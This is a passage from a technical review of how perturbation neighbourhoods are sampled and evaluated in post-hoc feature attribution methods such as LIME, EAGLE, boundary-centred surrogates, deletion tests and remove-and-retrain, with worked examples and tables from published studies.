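where zᵢ is a sampled input and wᵢ its weight. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀAv adds up the weighted squared distances that the samples move in that direction. In the bank's sample this is zero for income, and every coefficient for income fits the outputs equally well.

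Full coverage is impossible in high dimensions. A box over n features has 2ⁿ corners, which is 1,024 for ten features and about 10¹⁵ for an image with 50 patches. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu et al.) uses 20 or 30 steps per image, although a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

If the features' effects add up, only a few of the corners need to be tested. With seven features, eight well-chosen corners out of 128 are enough to find the seven slopes and a constant. Interactions are harder to detect. If the output changes only when ten particular patches are hidden together, a random mask that hides each patch with probability one half has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding all ten. Gradients also help, because each one gives the slope in every direction, though only at a single point.

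### Random draws

LIME draws each mask independently at random. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show how this can produce explanations that barely distinguish between patches. With 50 patches, a random mask keeps 25 on average, and 1,000 masks have only about a 1% chance of including one that keeps 40 or more. If the classifier no longer recognises the object when half the image is hidden, nearly all the outputs are close to zero. The regression then has almost no variation to fit, so every patch gets a similar, tiny coefficient.

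Rashid and colleagues measure this with range coverage, which is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the sampled outputs divided by the output for the whole image. If the classifier outputs 0.99 for the whole image and the percentiles are 0.01 and 0.05, range coverage is 0.04.

The proposed remedy is stratified sampling. For each mask, it draws a number q uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps each patch with probability q. Every number of kept patches is then equally likely, so about 22% of the masks keep 40 or more of 50 patches. On 150 ImageNet images with 1,000 samples each, stratified sampling covered the model's output range much better, raised the surrogate's average R² and made the coefficients differ more between patches. Where random masks already covered the range, the two methods gave similar maps.

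Why the maps improve is less clear. To avoid bias, Rashid and colleagues multiply each sample's weight by a factor that cancels the oversampling. With 50 patches, this factor is about 60 million times smaller for a mask that keeps 45 patches than for one that keeps 25, before LIME applies its own kernel. With enough samples, stratified and random masks would therefore give the same coefficients.

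The correction also reduces the effective sample size. Ignoring LIME's kernel, 1,000 stratified masks are equivalent to about 246 equally weighted masks for 50 patches. For 200 patches, they are equivalent to about 125, which is fewer than the number of coefficients. Noise makes coefficients differ more from patch to patch, so greater variation isn't necessarily an improvement. However, the method highlighted the same area of a hyena photograph whether the image had 50, 100, 150 or 200 patches, which is unlikely to result from noise alone.

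Drawing more random samples can't fix every fault. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), Koriche and colleagues report that their explanations, which must match the model at x, had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME's had with 100,000 on all four of their benchmarks.

### Choosing all the queries in advance

Optimal design is a field of statistics that studies where to take a limited number of measurements. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) applies it to LIME to save computation and energy. The method uses D-optimality, which chooses the samples that minimise the volume of the region of uncertainty around the fitted coefficients.

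A model's output has no random noise, so repeating a query at the same point adds no information. But a complex model's output can be jagged, and this roughness acts like noise in a straight-line fit. If the roughness shifts each output by up to e, a slope calculated from two points at a distance u on either side of x is wrong by up to e/u. Doubling u therefore halves the maximum error from roughness.

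The method works as follows:

1. Lay a grid of candidate points over the permitted range and give each an equal share of the queries.
2. Shift the shares towards the points that most reduce the uncertainty, until further shifts barely help.
3. Keep the points whose share exceeds a threshold, which is 1% in the example.
4. Put one query at each of these points, scatter the rest closely around them, and add x itself.
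5. Run the model and fit the weighted linear surrogate.

The first three steps don't use the model, so choosing the design requires no queries. With one feature, the design has two points, one on each side of x and equally far from it.

Taken literally, the published criterion would place these two points at the ends of the permitted range, because their kernel weights are equal and cancel out of the formula. In the paper's two-feature illustration, however, the points lie where the kernel weight is about an eighth, so the software presumably applies a limit on distance that the formula omits. Without some limit, the slope would no longer be local.

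Stadler and colleagues tested the method on a polynomial with one feature, at 11 inputs, with ten queries per explanation and 100 runs. The designed samples gave a lower average error than random ones at ten of the inputs, by up to 21%. At the remaining input, on the edge of the range, their error was 35% higher. These results show that designed samples can improve accuracy for the same number of queries, but the paper doesn't report how many random queries would be needed to match them.

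With one feature, the correlation between surrogate and model depends only on whether the fitted line rises or falls. At one input, it averaged 0.39 for random samples and 0.96 for designed ones, which implies that random sampling got the direction of the effect wrong in about 30% of runs.

A set of queries that is ideal for fitting a linear approximation is poor for detecting that the model is nonlinear. In the two-feature illustration, 499 of the 500 queries lie at or very near four points, and the remaining one is x. The model could behave quite differently between these points without affecting the fit.

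### Choosing the next query

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose samples in batches. Their method, EAGLE, treats the surrogate's coefficients as uncertain quantities and looks for the samples expected to reduce that uncertainty most. For a linear surrogate, this means choosing the candidate z with the highest score

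π(z) · zᵀVz, with V = (A + I)⁻¹,

where π(z) is the kernel weight and I is the identity matrix. The term zᵀVz is large if z lies in a direction that earlier samples have hardly explored, and π(z) keeps the choice close to x.

For example, suppose there are two features and the only sample so far is (1, 0), with weight 1. V is then ½ for the first feature and 1 for the second. Another sample at (1, 0) would score 0.5. A sample at (0, 1) with weight 0.9 would score 0.9, and one at (0, 2) with weight 0.2 would score 0.8, so EAGLE would choose (0, 1).

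EAGLE starts with ten random samples. It then draws 1,000 candidates, runs the model on the ten with the highest scores, updates V, and repeats until it has used 500 queries. Because V doesn't change within a batch, two of the ten can be nearly identical.

EAGLE adapts less than its description suggests. The score depends on where the earlier samples were but not on the model's outputs there, so one could choose all 500 samples before running the model. In effect, EAGLE builds a D-optimal design step by step. Chugh and colleagues illustrate it with samples on both sides of a decision boundary, but the score does not take the boundary's location into account.

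They measured stability as the overlap between the five top-ranked features in repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets. Each dataset contributed 50 inputs.

| Dataset | LIME | Best other rival | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.834 (Tilia) | 0.802 |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.721 (Tilia) | 0.775 |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.783 (Tilia) | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.648 (BayLIME) | 0.785 |
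| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.765 (BayesLIME) | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.920 (GLIME) | 0.825 |

Tilia fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model. BayesLIME (not to be confused with BayLIME) picks samples where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain, regardless of their distance from x. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty in the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500, a saving of 22% to 38%. This comparison favours EAGLE, which is designed to reduce that uncertainty. On a separate measure of whether signs and rankings agree between runs, EAGLE saved 52% to 88% of queries.

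A method that needs fewer queries can still take longer. With 500 queries on the COMPAS data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 and LIME 0.11. LIME could have used tens of thousands of random samples in the time EAGLE took, so careful selection is worthwhile only if each query is slow or expensive. The experiments measure how stable the explanations are, not whether they are right.

Chugh and colleagues conclude that the number of queries needed grows linearly with the number of features, d. Their theorem assumes that the model is linear apart from noise, and that coverage of even the least-covered direction grows by at least κ per query. Their bound on the number of queries is also inversely proportional to κ. But each sample has a length of at most 1, spread across d directions, so κ can't exceed 1/d and the bound grows at least as fast as d².

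### Samples on both sides of the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that a surrogate needs samples from both sides of the class boundary it is meant to approximate. A neighbourhood centred on x may not provide them, and one that preserves the decision never does, because it excludes inputs from other classes.

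The strength of this argument depends on what the model returns. Suppose the small model min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂ approves an applicant when its output is above 0.5, and the input is (2, 1). The model approves every applicant near this input.

- If the method sees only the label, all sampled inputs look the same, and both features get zero.
- If it sees the graded output, it finds slopes of (0, 0.1).
- The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.42, 0.84), where the slopes are (1, 0.1).

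The argument is decisive when the model outputs only labels. Graded outputs do make samples from one class informative, but the slopes at (2, 1) show only what would change the score slightly. The slopes at the boundary show what would overturn the approval. The method of Zhu and colleagues uses gradients of a loss, which require graded outputs, so it can get some information from within one class, but it can't show that a fall in x₁ would lead to a rejection.

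The algorithm of Laugel and colleagues has three steps:

1. Draw points in a growing sphere around x until one receives a different class, and take the nearest such point.
2. Draw samples evenly from a ball centred on that point.
3. Label them with the model's predicted classes and train a surrogate on the labels.

They compared it with LIME, which fits predicted probabilities, and with a version of LIME whose narrower kernel they tuned for each dataset. The models being explained were random forests. They scored each surrogate by its AUC on points drawn from a small ball around x. The AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other, and guessing gives 0.5.

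| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Boundary-centred surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The boundary-centred surrogate performs best on every dataset, but we can't tell why from this comparison. LIME draws its tabular samples from the whole range of the data, so it differs from the new method in both the spread and the centre of its samples. Laugel and colleagues didn't test a ball of samples around x itself, which would have separated the two effects. The AUC is also undefined when all the test points belong to one class, so we can't learn much from the scores about inputs far from the boundary, where centring on x differs most from centring on the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that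 a test ball too small to reach the boundary is a problem.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, also say that single-class neighbourhoods lead to "vacuous explanations". Their system lets a bank prove cryptographically that it computed an explanation correctly, without revealing its model. One version walks from x in several random directions until the class changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. This version's explanations were at least as faithful as those of ordinary LIME and sometimes more so, but generating the proof took 4.9 minutes instead of 1.2. The paper measured faithfulness by how often the surrogate and the model predict the same class near x. When x is far from the boundary, a surrogate that always predicts x's class would get a perfect score, so this test can't settle the dispute either.

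In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) surround the boundary more tightly. They draw 150 points close to x, then use one adversarial attack to push each point just across the boundary and a second to bring it just back over. A logistic regression fitted to the resulting 300 points gives the attribution.

ABLE was tested on six tabular datasets with three networks each. Its best version had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. At least one version of ABLE beat all its rivals in 16 of the 18 cases, and both losses were on the TabNet network. The overlap between the top five features before and after a small change to the input was also slightly higher for ABLE, at 0.90 to 0.93 against 0.88 for LIME.

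The R² figures aren't directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's is a small ball. They also say that the fastest version needs 300 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME, but the 300 are only the points used for fitting. Each attack must also calculate gradients and check whether the class has changed.

Boundary methods also have a weakness with images, because the nearest input of another class is often an adversarial example that looks identical to x. The surrogate may then describe a quirk of the network rather than what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

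### When realistic samples can't separate two features

Coverage conflicts with closeness to data when features are strongly correlated. In the table with duplicate columns, the models x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ give the same output on every realistic sample. The data determine that the two coefficients sum to 1, but not how that sum is divided between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

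LIME's ridge penalty can hide the problem. The penalty shrinks coefficients, so with a weak penalty LIME returns about (½, ½) for all three models. This result is stable from run to run and fits almost perfectly, but the equal split comes from the penalty.

A single query at (1, 0) would distinguish the models, which return 1, ½ and 2 there. Realistic samples never reduce the uncertainty in the direction (1, −1), so a criterion that rewards information, such as EAGLE's, would favour inputs like (1, 0) even though a realism criterion would exclude them.

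Correlations below 1 make the separation expensive instead of impossible. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends checking

R²ⱼ = 1 − Var(Xⱼ | the other features) / Var(Xⱼ),

the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. A value near 1 warns that the feature hardly ever varies by itself. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99, R²ⱼ is 0.98. Estimating their separate coefficients as precisely as for independent features would then take about 50 times as many samples. With a correlation of 0.85, it would take about 3.6 times as many.

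Unrealistic inputs can help separate the features, but attributions that rely on them can be manipulated. Taufiq and colleagues describe an attack on models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, on real inputs. The attacker changes the model's behaviour away from the data so that the Shapley values give the sensitive feature no credit.

One option is to stop estimating separate effects for correlated features. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) suggests grouping them, or keeping one from each group. Realistic samples can determine the effect of a group, just as they determine the sum of 1 in the example. This requires varying the group's features together, because *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that the single-feature measures it studies aren't enough to work out the joint importance of a pair. For the bank,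 a combined figure for two matching columns would show how much they matter together, but finding out which one the model uses would still require an input that no applicant has ever submitted.

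## How to test whether a neighbourhood gives reliable importance

Four properties of an attribution need separate tests:

- Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model over a stated set of inputs.
- Validity is whether the sampled inputs could occur.
- Stability is how little the attribution changes when one repeats the procedure or alters something that shouldn't matter.
- Correctness is agreement with an answer known in advance.

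An attribution can do well on the first three and still fail the fourth. LIME's does when it splits importance equally between duplicate columns but the model uses only one of them.

### Fidelity close to the input

A fidelity score depends on where one measures it. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and explained its predictions at 50 inputs on the decision boundary. For each input, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 samples generated with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, then compared the surrogate with the network on 4,500 new samples.

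| Distance from the input | Share of test samples | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the error of a constant prediction, here the network's average output over the fitting samples. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the constant.

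The error close to the input is twice the overall error, but so few samples fall there that they contribute only about 9% of the total. At the 50 inputs themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The network returned between 0.49 and 0.51 at all of them, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would have been off by at most 0.01.

Burger's case is hard because each crescent is only about two units across, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 covers most of the data, and because the network's output changes fastest at the boundary. A narrower neighbourhood would probably reduce the gap. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its class labels did not reduce it, since the error near the input was then 0.1093.

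Infidelity, which measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of a perturbation, depends on a neighbourhood in the same way. Sarpong and Commey give the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for random perturbations I that one subtracts from x:

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is a least-squares fit over those perturbations, so the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best, just as the choice of neighbourhood determined which slope fitted x³ best.

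### Unusual inputs and impossible ones

Burger's second experiment separates two faults in sampled inputs. Some inputs are unusual, such as those with a rare combination of age and income, and others break a rule, such as the rule that age can't be negative.

Preserving the correlations between features helps keep samples close to real records. In data on breast tumours, radius and perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. With independent noise on each, 66% of samples were unusually far from real records, compared with 12% when the noise had the same correlation as the data. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, about 7% of samples were unusually far from real records with either kind of noise.

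Correlated noise did not fix the second fault, that samples can break physical constraints. Burger sampled around 250 records from the Adult dataset of US census data, using five numerical columns. Independent noise broke a constraint in 72.9% of samples, and correlated noise in 73.2%. Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. Someone with no capital gains or losses has a zero in both columns, and symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of samples. Drawing real records from the 150 nearest neighbours never broke a constraint.

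How often samples break a physical constraint depends heavily on the columns. On a different set of six Adult columns, only 0.2% of samples from LIME's own sampler did so, because the only numerical columns were age and weekly hours, which are rarely near zero. Almost every sample contained a fractional age or number of hours, but Burger counts this as a difference in recording rather than an impossibility.

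He also warns that invalid samples don't prove that a surrogate is inaccurate. Impossible inputs may be useful for testing how a model handles corrupted records, but probably not for explaining decisions about ordinary applicants. Someone explaining those decisions should know if three-quarters of the samples describe applicants who couldn't exist.

### Rankings that change while the fit stays the same

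In the third experiment, Burger changed only the sampling. The model was always the same random forest, trained on the six Adult columns. For each of 250 records, he drew 1,500 samples from the 150 nearest training records and fitted LIME's linear surrogate. He then repeated the fit with a fresh draw, with columns shuffled independently, and with LIME's own sampler. He scored every surrogate on the 50 nearest records that had not been used to train the forest or fit the surrogate.

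| Sampling | Top feature changed | Squared error | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | (reference) | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Real records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

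The second row shows that redrawing from the same records changed the top feature in 8% of cases, so shuffling accounts for only 8 to 12 of the 16 to 20 percentage points. Even so, the error hardly changed. Two surrogates can fit equally well but rank different features as most important, and fidelity gives no basis for choosing between them.

LIME's sampler changed the ranking far more and also gave a worse fit. It draws from the whole dataset instead of the neighbourhood, uses a different scale and samples each column independently, and Burger points out that the comparison can't isolate which of these differences matters. The test records were also the nearest real ones, which favours surrogates fitted to nearby real records. Nobody knows whether the reference ranking was right, so the 90% doesn't show how often LIME was wrong. All 250 records come from repeated splits of one dataset,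 so the percentages may not carry over to others.

For comparison with the last column, the same detector flagged 10.1% of real records it had not seen. Samples drawn from near neighbours were therefore more typical than real data. LIME's samples were less realistic, but wider coverage may partly make up for that.

### What blanked images can test

Insertion and deletion scores don't require a surrogate, so they can compare any attributions that rank pixels. But computing them means running the model on partly blanked images, which a closeness-to-data condition excludes. If the output falls after a deletion, the deleted pixels may have mattered, or the network may handle damaged images poorly.

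In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with noise, a constant colour, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the substitute.

Even for a linear model, the right feature ranking can depend on how the features are perturbed. For 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so a good ranking puts x₂ first. Adding 1 to x₁ changes the output by 3 and adding 1 to x₂ changes it by 1, so a good ranking then puts x₁ first. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion are optimal for perturbations that replace pixels with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are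 optimal for those that add uniform noise. Han and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in their life-expectancy experiment.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues' explanation for this does not favour insertion. They measured how unusual each altered image was to the network by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for other images. Images far outside the distribution contributed 80% of the insertion score, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not far outside it. An insertion test begins with a blank image, so a method scores well if its first few pixels quickly give the network something it recognises, whichever substitute fills the rest. This undermines Zhu and colleagues' decision to trust insertion more than deletion.

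None of the substitutes Picard and colleagues tested, including inpainting, both removed the information and kept the image in-distribution. With most of them, the network still predicted some class confidently when the substitute filled the entire image. They propose an image optimised to make all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer zero, which improves the compromise between removing information and staying in-distribution. This image differs between networks, so it is better suited to comparing methods on one network than to comparing networks.

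Researchers can also optimise an attribution for these scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does so openly, and repeats its evaluation with two kinds of perturbation because the scores are sensitive to the kind used. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly and reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. A high score obtained by optimising for it is weak evidence that the ranking reflects how the network handles the original photograph.

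### Retraining and its corrections

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2019. It deals with the unfamiliar images by training a new model on them, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. In their tests, many popular attribution methods did no better than random deletion.

This test can mislead because the new model can use information the old one ignored. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. A correct attribution ranks x₁ first, so the test deletes x₁. The new model then uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, which gives the correct attribution the worst possible score.

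Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found a second fault, which they call the sign issue. The test deletes features with large positive attributions and leaves those with negative ones. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, where whiskers are visible in 60% of the cat photographs and 20% of the dog photographs. A photograph with visible whiskers then has a 75% chance of showing a cat. Whiskers get positive attributions in cat photographs, where the test deletes them, and negative attributions in dog photographs, where they stay. After the deletions, visible whiskers always mean a dog, and the retrained model can exploit this new clue.

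Cai and colleagues reproduced the puzzling result on three small image datasets, where the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random deletion with 90% of the features deleted. They suggest two corrections. One is to delete features by the absolute size of their attributions, and the other is to keep the highest-ranked features and delete the rest, so that good attributions lead to high accuracy.

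They also briefly retrain only the network's final layer instead of the whole network. Using 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds makes the keep version about 100 times faster. Freezing the other layers also limits how much the tested network can differ from the one being explained.

Integrated Gradients came first on all three small datasets under the keep versions of the tests. Cai and colleagues see this as a sign that their tests work, because theory favours that method. But the tests fill deleted pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, and the results of Picard and colleagues suggest that this match gives a method an advantage. On ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients performed almost the same as random ranking, and averaging it over noisy inputs restored its performance.

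One possible cause appears in the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1). On the straight path from (0, 0), the two features are always equal, so both gradients are zero and neither feature gets any credit, although changing either one alone would change the output. Noise moves the sampled inputs off that line, where the gradients are nonzero and show that each feature affects the output.

Another correction, remove-and-debias, fills deleted pixels by noisy interpolation to reduce the information that leaks through the deletions. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that remove-and-debias scores, like those of other popular tests, still vary inconsistently between models, datasets and stages of training. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the original test, which it presents as a more rigorous check than ordinary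 perturbation scores, and reports the lowest accuracy for its own method. Given the work of Cai and colleagues, that result would be more convincing alongside a version of the test that keeps the top features.

### Stability and its blind spots

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index. Let E(x) be the attribution, τ a small random change and d a distance between attributions. The drift and the index are

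Δ(x) = E[d(E(x), E(τ(x)))] and ERI(x) = 1/(1 + Δ(x)).

An index of 1 means the attribution never changes. Variants of the index add noise to the input, merge duplicate features, compare successive versions of the model, shift the data, or move to the next step of a time series.

The small model min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂ has gradient (0, 0.1) at the input (1.1, 1). With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 16% of noisy copies have x₁ below 1, where the gradient is (1, 0.1). The drift is therefore 0.16 and the index is 0.86. The plain gradient scores lower here because the model really does bend near the input. If the model returned percentages instead of fractions, the drift would be 100 times larger and the index would be 0.06, unless the distance used ignored scale.

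The published results show similar difficulties. These are the drifts for a classifier of brain-activity recordings:

| Attribution | Input noise | Duplicate features | Next time step | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| Random numbers | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |

Random numbers look unstable in the first two columns but more stable than both real methods in the last two. The paper also lists a negative drift for SHAP on another dataset, which is impossible because drift is a distance. The paper's preferred method has zero drift by construction.

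The main limitation, which Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that an explainer that always returns the same numbers gets a perfect index but has no value. When they used attributions to select features for a simple predictor, the constant explainer gave an R² of about 0, while Gradient × Input gave 0.87 despite an index of only 0.21 over time. They call stability necessary for a useful explanation, which is doubtful where a small change in the input really changes how the model works.

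In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid penalising such changes by comparing x only with nearby inputs that receive a similar score for the predicted class. In their example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06. An ordinary stability test on these copies would not separate the attribution's fragility from the network's.

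One test involves training a small generative network for each image to produce near-copies with similar scores, which takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph. On digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, the test's measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for a well-trained and a badly trained network. Under an older measure, Integrated Gradients moved from last place to fourth between the two networks on the photographs.

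A consistent order isn't necessarily correct, since a measure that didn't depend on the network would also give the same order every time. In practice, Kiourti and colleagues also allow a large difference in scores, so the condition mostly requires only that the predicted class stay the same. Similar outputs can also have different causes. The small model returns 1.1 at both (1.1, 1) and (0.95, 1.5), but x₁ has no local effect at the first point and a strong one at the second. In Kiourti and colleagues' results, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which is a reason for caution about treating stability as a goal.

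### Tests with a known answer

For a trained network, there is usually no correct attribution to compare with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for simplified convection whose solutions are chaotic. They trained a network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. Because the equations are exact, one can calculate how each starting value affects the true forecast without using the network.

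They calculated three reference answers from the equations. The first is the local derivative, which corresponds to the plain gradient. The second multiplies that derivative by the state, like Gradient × Input, and the third integrates the derivative along a path from a baseline, like Integrated Gradients. Each attribution method therefore has a reference that uses the same kind of neighbourhood.

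With a matching reference, attribution sizes correlated with the true values at 0.86 to 0.99, except for one method that discards negative contributions. With a mismatched reference, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. The signs were less sensitive to the mismatch, agreeing in 90% to 100% of cases with the matching reference and 65% to 76% with a mismatched one. Comparing a correct attribution with the right answer for a different neighbourhood can therefore make it look badly wrong.

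The study also found that good forecasts don't guarantee realistic explanations. The attributions generally matched their references best in the unstable region between the system's two lobes, where forecast errors tended to be larger, and worst in the calm regions, where forecasts were better. Errors don't grow quickly in the calm regions, so a network can learn the wrong slopes there and still forecast well.

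That finding concerns the network as much as the attribution methods. The plain gradient is the exact derivative of the network, so if it differs from the derivative of the equations, the network has learned the wrong dynamics and the gradient correctly reflects them. The test also doesn't show which of the three neighbourhoods to use. Because it has only three inputs, it doesn't show how the methods would behave on images or wide tables either.

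Higgs and colleagues also object to stability scores, using an example from their own field. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in the weather can have large consequences, so an explanation that stayed the same would be unrealistic.

Another approach is to train models whose behaviour one can measure separately. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compares two inputs that differ in one factor, such as the background of a photograph. It reveals both gradually from the same blank state and records the difference between the model's outputs at each stage. If the complete inputs get different outputs, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the complete inputs get nearly the same output, all earlier differences count as fragility.

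Suppose a classifier scores both complete photographs 0.9 but scores their half-revealed versions 0.7 and 0.3. The difference of 0.4 between the half-revealed versions is fragility. A method that added up responses along the path would credit the background with an effect that never appears in a complete photograph.

To check the evidence score, You trained classifiers to recognise shapes in scenes where wall colour was correlated with the correct answer. Reversing that correlation shows how much each classifier relies on the wall, because a classifier that uses it loses accuracy. Across 52 saved versions of the classifiers, the loss in accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape. In an audit of 72 models on natural images, changing only the way the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed,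 while fragility more than quadrupled, so most of the extra response came from the partly revealed inputs. The split between evidence and fragility depends on a threshold for when two final outputs count as different.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text. The tester adds a word that reveals the label to the training texts, confirms that the model uses it, and checks whether the attribution ranks it near the top. They also recommend checking that the attribution changes substantially when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, fails this check. Passing is weak evidence, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

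### What to report about a neighbourhood

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Four items define the neighbourhood and how thoroughly the method sampled it:

- the baseline or the distribution of reference inputs
- the value function or the distribution of perturbations
- the path, or the rule for choosing samples
- the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining numerical error.

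The others cover the model and the exact output being explained, the definition of a feature, the axioms the method satisfies, a randomisation check, a faithfulness score, a stability score, and the known weaknesses that apply.

All this can fit in a few lines. Their example for Integrated Gradients specifies a baseline blurred over 30 pixels, a straight path with 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. It also reports an insertion score of 0.74 but doesn't name the image from which the insertion test starts. The score is hard to interpret without it, because the choice of starting image can matter a lot.

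The checklist asks how a study built its neighbourhood but requires few measurements of the result. The experiments above suggest several more:

- Fidelity at the input, close to it and over the whole neighbourhood, on samples not used for fitting, with a constant predictor for comparison.
- The share of sampled inputs that break known constraints and the share that a detector flags as unusual, next to the rate for real records.
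- The share of sampled inputs that keep the predicted class, if the method assumes an unchanged decision.
- The number of real records in the neighbourhood, which limits what an outside auditor can check.
- How often the top feature changes when one merely redraws the samples.
- Insertion and deletion scores with at least two substitutes for the missing pixels.

Most of these take little extra computation, because the model has already run on the samples. The redraws take more, but without them a reader can't tell whether two methods differ by more than two runs of the same method.

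When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features. They then recommend comparing the value functions and baselines, and finally measuring each method's numerical error against a run with a larger budget. They count the disagreement as substantive only if the methods still differ after all of these match.
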